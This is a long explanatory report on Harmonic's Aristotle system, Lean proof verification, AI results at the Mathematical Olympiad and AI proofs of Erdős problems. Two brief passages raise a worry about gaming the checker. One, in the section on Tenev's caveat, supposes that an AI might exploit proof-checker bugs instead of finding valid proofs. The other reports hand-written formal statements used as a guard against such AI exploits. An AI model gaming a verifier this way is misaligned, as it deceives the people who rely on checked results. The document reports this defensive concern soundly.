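# Vlad Tenev's case for formally verified "mathematical superintelligence" as trustworthy AI

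## Tenev, Harmonic and the argument for machine-checked reasoning

Vlad Tenev is the chief executive of Robinhood, an American online brokerage. In 2023 he and Tudor Achim, previously chief technology officer of the self-driving software firm Helm.ai, founded a second company, Harmonic. Its goal is what they call mathematical superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at mathematics and whose reasoning a computer can check. They argue for it largely as a way to make AI trustworthy. AI models make mistakes that are hard to spot, and they now produce more text, code and mathematics than people can read. Tenev and Achim therefore want AI to write its reasoning in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, works this way.

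### Tenev and his company

Tenev was born in Bulgaria, grew up in the United States from the age of five, and entered Stanford wanting to understand string theory. His questions kept leading him to the mathematics department, he recalled in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He switched to mathematics and in the late 2000s started a PhD at UCLA, where the celebrated mathematician Terence Tao taught him graduate analysis. He left after one year. In a 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, he cheerfully claimed "dropout status", though Robinhood's *Board of Directors* page lists a master's degree in mathematics from UCLA. He founded Robinhood with Baiju Bhatt in 2013 and still runs it.

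Achim is Harmonic's chief executive and Tenev is its executive chairman. The company raised $75 million in September 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million in November 2025, while its valuation rose from $325 million to $1.45 billion, according to Harmonic. The chipmaker Nvidia joined the November round in January 2026, when Harmonic had fewer than 30 employees and was still giving developers free access to Aristotle, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026). By October it was charging by usage and offering to verify software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*.

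Harmonic sells a remedy for the problem its founders describe. Sequoia Capital, which hosted the 2024 podcast, had also invested in the company, leading the first of those three rounds. These interests do not make the argument wrong, and outsiders can test most of its steps. They are a reason to read the company's advertising carefully, since on one point it makes a stronger claim than the founders do.

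### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura, then at Microsoft Research, started Lean in 2013 as a tool for proving that software does what it should. Tenev told Sequoia Capital that more mathematicians adopted it than de Moura had expected, and that by 2024 they may have been using it more than programmers were.

On The Cognitive Revolution, Achim compared Lean's proof checking to chess. A theorem is like the claim that one given position can be reached from another, and a proof is a list of moves. The kernel, the small part of Lean that determines whether a proof is accepted, checks each move against the rules. If every move is legal and the last one produces the claimed position, the theorem holds.

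Harmonic's claim to trustworthiness rests on the difference between finding a proof and checking it. Finding the steps may take brilliance or an enormous amount of computing, but checking them is routine, and the result does not depend on whether a careless language model or a great mathematician found them.

A very small proof shows what the moves look like. Achim's example of a deduction starts from a statement A, the rule "if A then B" and the rule "if B then C", and arrives at C. In Lean it takes two lines:

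```lean
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (a : A) (ab : A → B) (bc : B → C) : C :=
  bc (ab a)
```

The first line is the formal statement of the exact claim: for any propositions A, B and C, if *a* is a proof of A, *ab* is a proof that A implies B, and *bc* is a proof that B implies C, then C is true. The second line is the proof, which applies *ab* to *a* to get a proof of B, then applies *bc* to that result to get a proof of C.

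Lean treats a proof of "A implies B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Every function in a programming language has a type, a label for the kinds of things it takes in and returns. Achim told Sequoia Capital that in Lean, the input types are a theorem's assumptions and the output type is its conclusion, so a program that compiles with those types is a proof. If someone tries to skip a step and writes `bc a` on the second line, Lean rejects it because *bc* takes a proof of B and *a* is a proof of A.

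That little proof needs no axioms, but most of mathematics does. Lean's underlying rules for functions and types go by the name of the calculus of constructions, and mathematicians working in Lean normally add three axioms:

- Propositional extensionality: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- Quotient soundness: when a mathematician lumps related objects together, as one does in treating 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number, the related objects become equal.
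- Choice: from any collection that is not empty, one may pick an element.

Each of the three axioms would fit in a tweet, Achim says. The short list matters because a proof that relied on a hidden extra axiom could establish anything. Lean has a command that prints every axiom behind a theorem. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran it on the November 2026 AI-written proof of that famous conjecture about prime numbers. The command printed only these three axioms.

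Hardly anyone builds a proof directly from the axioms. Mathlib, an open-source library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written in Lean, supplies most of what a proof needs. The copy that Sutherland checked had 8,322 files. Tenev likens using a Mathlib theorem to calling a function from a software library. When Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked Aristotle to prove that 2 plus 2 equals 4, it cited the Mathlib theorem for it. Using Mathlib's theorems requires no extra trust because the kernel has checked each one, but using its definitions does. If the definition of "prime number" were subtly wrong, the kernel would still accept every theorem that used it, but those theorems would be about some other set of numbers.

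### The argument in five premises

Neither founder sets the argument out as a list. Put together from what they told The Cognitive Revolution, it runs as follows.

1. **Mathematics is reasoning** (Achim). To do mathematics is to break an understanding down into small logical steps that other people can verify for themselves.
2. **AI output is outgrowing human review** (Tenev). AI systems will go from proofs of five or ten pages to proofs of 5,000 pages, and nobody reads a 5,000-page proof.
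3. **Checking has to stay cheap as proofs grow** (Tenev). The time it takes to validate a proof must not rise in step with the proof's complexity.
4. **Lean makes checking cheap** (both). Once Lean accepts a proof, no referee has to go through it.
5. **The same holds for software** (both). AI can already write programs of more than a million lines, which raises the same question of who will read them, so software too will move into languages that a machine can verify.

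They conclude that people can rely on such a system's output without relying on the system, or even understanding it. Achim says that researchers who study the inner workings of AI models often do so in order to trust them, whereas Harmonic dealt with trust at the outset by making the output checkable.

The first premise contains two claims. One is that skill in mathematics transfers, so an AI trained on it will also be good at many other things. Tenev supports this with his own career, telling Sequoia Capital that after abstract algebra he found code and contracts easy to pick up. One person's career is weak evidence about neural networks. Achim offered better evidence, the observation that training models on code improves their reasoning, and Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* presents the system's results on software as a test of the same hypothesis. Of the two claims, the argument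 about trust depends only on the second, that the reasoning people want to rely on can be expressed as steps a kernel can check.

The founders disagree a little about how far machine-checked reasoning can extend. Achim limits it to problems where people can agree on what counts as a valid step, which includes mathematics and much of software but probably not history essays. Tenev can imagine Aristotle one day pulling in the news, writing down axioms and checking facts. But Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and the accuracy of a news story depends almost entirely on whether the assumptions are true. Achim acknowledges a similar limit in physics. He expects that by 2030 AI will have produced perhaps five consistent theories that unite gravity with quantum mechanics, and that physicists will need new colliders to find out which one is right.

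Premises 2 to 4 look stronger at the end of 2026 than they did when Tenev and Achim argued for them. In July 2025, Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* described a "verification problem" in which AI tools were turning their users from creators into checkers. The most extreme case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came as 17 million lines of Lean. At one line a second, a reader would need more than six months without sleep to get through it. Lean's users certified it within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Sutherland recorded that one independently written checker processed the whole exported proof in under half an hour. Tenev's wording of the third premise needs a small correction, because the computer's share of the work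 still grows with the length of the proof. Only the human share, reading the statement and the definitions it uses, stays roughly constant.

The fifth premise needs the most work. It has precedents. For example, Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what, according to Lean's own website. But before a program can be verified, somebody has to write a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, whereas mathematicians settled the statements of famous conjectures long ago. Tenev saw this early, predicting to Sequoia Capital that engineers would spend less time reviewing code together and more time working out specifications.

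For a general audience, Tenev uses a simpler comparison between a calculator, which is reliable but can express very little, and a chatbot, which can express almost anything but whose work users sometimes have to double-check. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Aristotle is meant to be a calculator one can talk to. This describes the aim well, but it omits that someone who talks to Aristotle in English relies on the AI to work out what the sum is, whereas a calculator user types it in.

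### How the argument changed between 2024 and 2026

The 2024 conversation with Sequoia Capital was mostly about how to make an AI that is very good at mathematics, with trust as a secondary theme. Lean was discussed as a source of training data. The system attempts problems, Lean checks whether the attempts are right, and the results are used in the next round of training. This appealed to Achim because a system can keep improving at mathematics without limit, whereas a program that learns a board game by playing against itself eventually reaches perfect play. He acknowledged that Lean shows whether a proof is correct but not whether a failed attempt was getting closer. Verified software was mentioned as a hope for the next five or ten years.

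When Harmonic launched Aristotle in July 2025, after the system's gold-medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, it made reliability the selling point. The company pitched Aristotle for high-stakes uses where accuracy is critical and offered it to the public in an iPhone app.

By February 2026 the bottleneck in human review had become central to the founders' argument, and they told The Cognitive Revolution that the debate over whether AI should do mathematics formally was settled. Their confidence came from a technical change. In 2024 Tenev had said that AI could not yet reliably turn an everyday situation into Lean code, but Achim now reported that users were uploading the full text of mathematics papers and getting a formal version back after a few runs. The meaning of the company's slogan, "mathematical superintelligence", had also shifted slightly. Farnam Street's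 *Inside the Mind of Robinhood Co-Founder Vlad Tenev* summarises it as AI that solves problems beyond the best human mathematicians. In February Tenev described it as the combination of AI with formal verification, a description that a system could fit without being superhuman at anything.

The notes to a March 2026 episode, Summation's *Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim on mathematical superintelligence* (2026), contain the strongest promise about software, "the end of buggy software". They also include a forecast that somebody will solve the first Millennium Prize problem by 2027 or 2028. Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven problems, which carry prizes of $1 million each, in the early 2000s, so the forecast presumably means the first solved by AI. In 2024 Tenev had guessed 2029 for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which is also one of the seven.

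Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, before both dates. AI wrote the proof in Lean, much as Harmonic's founders had predicted, but it came from a different company. By then, writing Lean was no longer a specialist skill. In February, Tenev was still citing the effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of dozens of mathematicians collaborating around the world. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Anthropic had fully formalized the theorem the week before and "hardly caused a stir", and that people who want Lean code can now have AI generate it. These developments support the argument but are less clearly good for Harmonic, because none of the five premises depends on Aristotle in particular.

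### What "hallucination-free" can mean

A hallucination is a false or unsupported output that an AI model presents as true. At its launch, Harmonic called Aristotle "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free", and the company credits it with "eliminating hallucinations" in *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence*.

Achim, by contrast, told The Cognitive Revolution that hallucinations are "a key part of a reasoning system" because they let a model explore what no human has written down before. He sees little sense in searching for a language model that never hallucinates. Aristotle makes a lot of mistakes and tries many paths that go nowhere. He said the component that proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language makes mistakes in "enormous quantities". Tenev agreed, adding that some of the most creative people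 are the ones who hallucinate the most.

The advertising and the interview can both be right, because they describe different stages of the work. Achim is describing the search, in which wild guesses are useful and use up only computing time. The advertising describes the final output. A wrong guess that Lean rejects before anyone sees it is hardly a hallucination in the usual sense, since the system never presents it as true. The claim Harmonic can defend is that the checker rejects false steps before they reach the user. When the search fails, the user gets no proof, which is much better than getting a wrong answer stated with confidence.

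Even this covers only the part of the output written in Lean. The iPhone app shows a solution in English next to the code that verifies it, and Aristotle's Lean files include comments that explain the proof. The kernel checks neither the English nor the comments. A person who reads only the explanation still has to trust a language model, though anyone who can read Lean can consult the correct proof beside it.

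### Tenev's caveat

Tenev told The Cognitive Revolution that Lean does away with human checking, provided there is no bug in the kernel or in "how you've set up the statement".

The kernel is the smaller worry, but bugs found in 2026 showed that it is a real one. For years Lean's users found very few bugs that could let a false proof through. Then AI models became good at finding bugs, and a short spike of such flaws turned up in the kernel and in other proof checkers, according to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*. Some people began to wonder whether an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner, who develops Lean, has not seen an AI agent try this unprompted. The standard precaution is to run a proof through several checkers by different programmers, in the hope that no two share a flaw. Breitner has since written a checker with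 a formal proof of its own correctness.

Extra checkers can't catch a badly set up statement, since all of them will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. For the Riemann hypothesis, this problem was avoidable because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A user who types a question into Aristotle in English usually has no vetted statement to compare with, because the AI writes the formal statement as well as the proof. When Labenz entered "all is love", Aristotle replied that the claim was philosophical and outside what Lean can prove. Tenev told him that the first version would have built a theory around the sentence and returned a correct proof that it is probably true.

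## How Aristotle finds proofs, and what its 2025 Olympiad result showed

Harmonic's first public evidence for its approach came from competition mathematics. In 2024 the first version of Aristotle scored 90% on MiniF2F, up from 83% a month earlier, according to Harmonic's *One month in*. MiniF2F is a benchmark of 488 problems from high-school competitions and from high-school and undergraduate courses. The system is given a formal statement of each problem and has to prove it, so the benchmark does not test translation from English.

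Harmonic called the 90% a new state of the art, but it had changed the benchmark first. It moved the statements to Lean 4, the current version of the language, and corrected many that were wrong, including some that had become trivial or impossible to prove. It also reshuffled the problems into sets of 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for the final test. The corrections were sensible, since proving an accidentally trivial statement is no measure of a system's ability, but they make it hard to compare the 90% with scores on the original benchmark, which has two sets of 244 problems. The new validation and test sets are also small. If both of Harmonic's scores refer to a set of 48, the system went from solving 40 problems to solving 43.

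The question soon stopped mattering, because by July 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover, a rival system that also works in Lean, had solved all but one problem in the original test set, according to *Seed-Prover* (2025). By then both companies had moved on to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for pre-university students.

### Searching for a proof

Harmonic described its Olympiad system that October in a technical report, *Aristotle* (2025). The system has three parts: a search that builds proofs step by step, a loop that suggests intermediate results, and a separate solver for geometry. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution in February 2026 that Aristotle "now looks quite different", with many parts consolidated, so the version customers use now may differ from this 2025 design.

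The search starts from a Lean file with gaps where proofs should be. Each gap has a state, made up of a goal and the facts available for proving it. A large language model takes in the state, the steps taken so far and, if there is one, a proof in ordinary language. It then proposes an action, which is Lean code containing one or more tactics (commands that each carry out a step of a proof). Lean runs the action and returns whatever is left to prove. The same model scores states by how promising they look.

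Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One action splits the problem into two cases, n even and n odd, which produces two new states. Another rewrites the expression as n(n + 1) and produces one. A single successful action is enough to prove the original state, but an action succeeds only if every state it produces is proved. The search therefore picks the action with the highest plausible value, then works on whichever of the resulting states has the lowest. If the odd case can't be proved, the split fails, and it is better to find that out before working for hours on the even case.

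To choose between actions, Harmonic uses a variant of a formula called PUCT, for "Predictor Upper Confidence bound applied to Trees". The company does not specify its variant. The standard version is:

```
score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))
```

Here Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found so far after taking action *a* in state *s*, and P(s, a) is how strongly the model favoured that action beforehand. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, N(s) is the total number of tries for all actions in that state, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Harmonic estimates P by sampling the model repeatedly and counting how often each action comes up. It doesn't use the model's probability for a single piece of text, because that would underrate actions that can be written in several equivalent ways.

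In the following example, which uses invented numbers, *c* is 1 and the search has made 16 tries so far, so √N(s) is 4.

| Action | P | Tries | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use induction on n | 0.5 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.5 × 4/13 = 0.65 |
| Split into even and odd | 0.3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.90 |
| Rewrite as n(n + 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.70 |

The search picks the split. If its pessimistic estimates are 0.8 for the even case and 0.4 for the odd case, it works on the odd case next. Suppose the work on the odd case goes badly and the split's average value drops to 0.40. After four tries, the split's score is about 0.65, while the rewrite's has risen to 0.71. The search therefore turns to the rewrite, which has the lowest average value of the three actions but has hardly been tried.

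Aristotle can also try to prove that a goal is false. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41 × 41, so the plausible claim that it is always prime is false. Once the search finds a counterexample like this, it can drop the goal and any action that depended on that goal.

The model reasons at length before each action but has no access to that reasoning at later steps, so the plan is carried forward by the ordinary-language comments it writes in the Lean file. Early in training, Harmonic had to force the model to write comments. Later, the reward for finding proofs was enough to keep it writing them throughout, which is decent evidence that they help.

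### Lemmas, training and geometry

For harder problems, a second system breaks the theorem into lemmas, smaller results that lead up to it. The loop runs as follows:

1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It reorganises that proof into a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean returns error messages for any statement that does not work as code, and the model corrects it.

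Next, the search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem itself. If the theorem is still unproved, the system marks which lemmas were proved and prompts the model for a revised list that keeps them. The model's instructions say that the strategy may be wrong, or that it may be right but divided into steps that are too big. Achim described this arrangement to The Cognitive Revolution as context management, because the search can work on a small step without keeping the whole problem in context.

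This loop is the error-prone part of Aristotle that Achim talks about. A false or badly translated lemma wastes only computing time, because the formal statement of the theorem stays fixed.

Harmonic trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The tasks came from a collection of mathematical statements too large to translate into Lean by hand, so Harmonic built an AI system to do it, a process called autoformalization. Harmonic filtered out the trivial proofs that the search found, and the model learned from the rest which actions to propose. It learned to score states by comparing those in successful proofs with nearby ones that the search had disproved, or had failed to prove after a lot of effort. Harmonic also reused the proofs of intermediate goals, treating each goal as a separate problem.

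When Harmonic runs Aristotle at large scale, the system keeps training while it works on a problem. It attempts the theorem and its lemmas, retrains on the record of those attempts, and tries again. Before the Olympiad, Harmonic found that this retraining let the system solve some problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of searching.

Aristotle sends plane geometry problems to a separate solver based on DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. The solver's engine, Yuclid, works outside Lean. It first finds all the geometric rules whose conditions hold numerically in a diagram. Then it alternates between applying those rules and solving equations about quantities such as lengths, until it reaches the goal or can deduce nothing new. On a standard set of 30 Olympiad problems, Yuclid solved 17 and ran out of deductions on the other 13, in about 0.4 seconds on a single processor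 core. Problems like those 13 usually require adding a helpful point or line to the diagram, which a language model suggests in AlphaGeometry's approach.

### Five problems out of six

The IMO has six problems, worth seven points each. In July 2025, Aristotle proved the first five, which corresponds to 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. Aristotle failed on the sixth problem, which was by far the hardest, as did the other AI systems at gold-medal level. Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), ran many copies of the lemma loop in parallel, and repeated it several times.

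Problem 1 is about lines passing through a triangular grid of points. People usually prove it using the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. That is obvious in a picture but awkward to state in Lean, so Aristotle found an algebraic argument about permutations instead.

Problem 4 shows most clearly what formalization adds. The task is to find every number that can start an infinite sequence in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before (a proper divisor is any divisor except the number itself). The number 6 works, for example, because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so every term is 6. One of Aristotle's informal drafts included a case in which one term is smaller than the term before. The draft's conclusion was that the sequence then "becomes strictly decreasing", and that this can happen only if the sequence eventually becomes constant.

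Both steps are wrong. One drop does not mean that every later term will drop, and a strictly decreasing sequence never becomes constant. An infinite strictly decreasing sequence of positive whole numbers cannot exist, because only finitely many positive whole numbers are smaller than its first term. A sequence of positive whole numbers that never rises, such as 9, 7, 7, 7 and so on, must eventually level off. The draft used "decreasing" for all three ideas: falling at every step, never rising, and falling at some point.

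In Lean these are three different formulas, and a proof has to establish a specific one. While formalizing the draft, Aristotle kept its main ideas, fixed this error and some related ones, and filled in the missing logic. The English comments in the finished file match the corrected argument.

This is direct evidence for Tenev's claim. A tired reader could easily miss the mistake in fluent prose, but the final proof does not contain it. Still, Harmonic chose this single example, so it shows that such repairs happen but gives little indication of how often. The draft also had the right basic idea. If that idea had been wrong, formalization would have kept users from accepting a false proof, but it would not have given them a correct one.

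### How well the gold-medal claim holds up

Harmonic's announcement stressed that the proofs "did not require human checking" because Lean had verified them down to foundational axioms. The company put the files online, and Lean users began examining them almost at once in a forum discussion that Meiburg, Myers and Asher (2025) started under the title *Harmonic*.

They found that the proof of Problem 3 and both proofs that Harmonic had published for Problem 4 used the command `native_decide`. It compiles a calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and accepts the result through an additional axiom. Accepting such a proof therefore means trusting Lean's compiler as well as its much smaller kernel. Achim defended the command as powerful and said that Harmonic rarely finds errors in it and that Aristotle can do without it with little loss in performance. Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator who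 also formalizes Olympiad problems, answered that a proof like this counts as informal until somebody removes the command.

The mathematics involved was very simple. The only use in Problem 3 was to confirm that 2 divides 8 exactly three times. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, reviewed all the uses by hand and thought they looked correct, but noted that two triggered internal errors and relied on default values. The proofs are almost certainly right. But "did not require human checking" was too strong, because careful users wanted a human check for two of the five problems, which Morrison did.

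Harmonic's staff translated the problems into Lean by hand, whereas students and some of the AI systems got them in ordinary language. Myers also noticed that the Lean statements already contained the answers to questions such as "find the smallest constant", and asked whether Aristotle had taken the test in "easy mode". Achim explained that a separate AI system had proposed the answers, and that the prover received only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. The technical report confirmed in October that a language model with basic mathematical tools had generated the candidate answers, and that translating the problem statements was the only human formalization step. This largely answers the "easy mode" concern, but Harmonic still wrote the formal statements used to test its own system, and two teams can write statements of the same problem that differ in difficulty. Myers had proposed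 common conventions before the contest and believed the IMO was ready to supply Lean versions. Achim argued that there were no official statements to use because no official AI competition existed, and that the IMO would be the right body to organise them.

Harmonic has disclosed much less about time and computing power. Its technical report gives the size of the model but not its running times or the total computing power used. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, asked on the forum how long the process had taken, and the thread contains no answer. In August 2025, she made a broader case against the excitement in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, writing that the systems working in Lean had needed rewritten questions and days of running time.

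Riehl also objected that AI developers often generate many solutions and submit the best one, as if several students had worked separately and handed in one paper. Harmonic's report describes running many attempts in parallel, so the objection holds for comparisons with students. It matters less to someone who only wants a correct proof, because Lean can identify a correct one among the attempts. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, had warned that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including their computing power and any human involvement. Anyone can use Harmonic's public files to recheck the proofs, but not to repeat the search that produced them. Achim suggested that doubters on the forum sign up and try the system on a problem of their own.

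Riehl's last point was that Olympiad problems are unlike research problems, which can take years instead of hours. Harmonic reports that Aristotle also did work outside competitions. During training, it proved several known theorems missing from Mathlib and found four false exercises in a Lean version of a textbook by Terence Tao, with a counterexample for each. These results are useful but are not research discoveries, and users only later applied Aristotle to open problems. Riehl does agree with Harmonic on the issue that matters most to the company. She calls formal proofs "uniquely trustworthy" and says that mathematicians should demand them from AI when accuracy matters.

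The 2025 contest was also a poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that AI solved rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth rated 50. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which also writes its proofs in Lean, had solved a problem rated 40. Aristotle's medal-level result therefore did not show that it could solve anything harder than AlphaProof already had.

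### Gold without Lean

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also scored 35 points, with proofs written in ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs within the 4.5 hours that students get, and that IMO coordinators marked them by the same criteria as students' solutions. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28, but they needed two to three days of computing and experts to translate the problems into formal language.

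So AI did not need Lean to reach this level or to be reliable at it. Epoch AI pointed out that the OpenAI and DeepMind models each had one submission per problem and solved five without a logical gap. Harmonic answers that checking a complicated proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard for a person as writing one. That is a good argument about long or unfamiliar proofs, but it has less force at the IMO, where experienced markers already know the problems thoroughly and machine checking has about the smallest advantage it will ever have.

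ByteDance's Seed-Prover result is the closest comparison with Harmonic's. Harmonic's technical report credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, but Riehl put it at silver, which is the official result. *ByteDance Seed Prover Achieves Silver Medal Score in IMO 2025* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reports that the IMO certified 30 points, with full marks on Problems 2 to 5 and two points on Problem 1. The system completed Problem 1 after four more days of searching, which explains why some accounts credit it with five problems. Like Harmonic, ByteDance had people translate the problem statements. The main technical difference is that Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and then revises it, while Aristotle builds a proof one step at a time.

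Official submissions were due by July 18, and one late proof left ByteDance with silver instead of gold. Harmonic announced its result on July 28 and has not published running times or said when it finished each proof. Its five proofs are evidence of what Aristotle could do, but they do not establish that it would have won gold under the same deadline.

Formal systems soon became faster. In December 2025, a new version of ByteDance's system proved the same five problems in 16.5 hours, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025).

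### The 2026 Olympiad

In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42. RedNote said that the rules barred human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

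InternetUA also reported a private test by the investor Deedy Das, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math all scored 42. Axiom, like Harmonic, builds AI that proves theorems in Lean, but none of these results is Harmonic's. An investor's test is weaker evidence than official marking, but it suggests that the score no longer separates formal systems from informal ones.

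Much of the specialized tooling used in 2025 has also become unnecessary. *MechGeo* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 described the 2026 geometry problem in an intermediate language, software converted the description into a Lean statement, and GPT-5.6 Sol then produced a 569-line proof in about 82 minutes. The proof needed no geometry engine outside Lean and used only the three standard axioms. The formal statement differed slightly from the original problem because it allowed some points to lie on the edges of triangles as well as inside them. In this case the change was safe because it made the theorem stronger.

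Other changes might not be safe, and Lean cannot distinguish them from safe ones. For the 2026 problems, another system, *Magenta* (2026), added a final judge that compares the original question and informal solution with the Lean statement and proof. If the formal version changes the problem or omits part of the argument, the judge marks the solution incomplete, even though Lean has accepted it.

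## Open mathematics problems and what a checked proof leaves unchecked

An Olympiad problem has a known solution and wording that its setters have tested, but an open problem may have neither. Aristotle's users began solving open problems in late 2025, around the time Harmonic was making the system available beyond its iPhone app. The company released a programming interface and a web version, then in March 2026 an agent that can carry out longer tasks on its own. Tenev's reason for widening access was that users, not the laboratory, should choose the problems and get the credit.

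The programming interface has an "informal" mode, as Labenz explained on The Cognitive Revolution. This mode makes the system much easier to use, but it leaves the AI to write the formal statement.

### Problem 124: a correct proof of an easier question

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Problem 124 starts with several different whole numbers, each at least 3, as bases. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen bases, if each power may appear only once.

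The difficulty depends on whether the zeroth power of each base, which is 1, counts. If it does, the proof is short. The powers of 3, 4 and 7, listed in order, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Under a known result called Brown's criterion, if an ordered list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list.

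To see that the criterion applies, let x be the next term on the list. For each base d, the powers already listed are 1, d, d², …, dᵐ⁻¹, where the next power, dᵐ, is at least x. They add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the earlier terms together add up to at least x − 1, as required.

In the harder version, the powers start at d¹ or later, and the bases must have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7, the list now begins 3, 4, 7, so no sum can equal 1 or 2, and the estimate above falls short. Erdős and three co-authors posed this version in a 1996 paper, and Erdős posed the easier one in two problem collections the following year.

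Boris Alexeev, a mathematician, gave the problem to Aristotle, which found a proof of the easier version and wrote it in Lean within hours. The news reached the Lean forum on November 30, and Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) records the discussion. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, wanted confirmation "before everyone goes crazy" that the formal statement matched Erdős's question and that nobody had already published a solution. He had noticed what looked like a flaw in an existing Lean version of the problem.

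Bloom answered that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But he judged it as hard as a competition problem and said the solution did not appear to address the harder version. The problem had stayed open for nearly 30 years mainly because few people, if any, had tried it. Bloom himself had written it on the site and moved on. Terence Tao placed it in a new category of low-hanging fruit, problems that are unexpectedly easy because of a technical flaw in their description.

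It is impossible to settle whether Aristotle answered the question Erdős meant. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind in 1997 and miswritten it. He also noted, as a reason for doubt, that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Lean cannot help here, because every step of the proof is valid and the discrepancy is between two versions of a question that Erdős wrote in ordinary language.

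For another of the problems, number 367, Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the Lean proof but wrote the final formal statement by hand to guard against exploits by the AI, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. The formalization took two to three hours.

### Problem 728: who did what

Problem 728 is about factorials, products such as 6! = 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The problem is to find how large k = a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × k!. For example, a = b = 6 and n = 11 give k = 1, and the condition holds because 11! × 1! is 77 times 6! × 6!.

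This question also had to be revised before an answer would mean much. If a = n, then k = b and the two products are identical, so k can be anything. Very large values of a and b also give easy solutions. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) excludes such cases by keeping a and b below a fixed fraction of n. People discussing the problem online had also replaced an older Lean statement with one closer to what Erdős seemed to intend. The proof establishes the new statement, which is that there are examples in which k lies between two chosen multiples of the logarithm of n.

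Kevin Barreto obtained the proof with two AI systems, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. Sothanaphan, who translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, calls the problem the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI autonomously. On Hacker News, a Harmonic employee posting as maxwells-daemon explained that Aristotle can translate an English proof into Lean, and believed it had done so here.

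If so, the central idea probably came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and Aristotle turned it into something people could rely on. That is less glamorous than solving the problem alone, but it is a good example of what Tenev and Achim argue for, because Lean checked the result and nobody had to decide how far to trust GPT-5.2 Pro.

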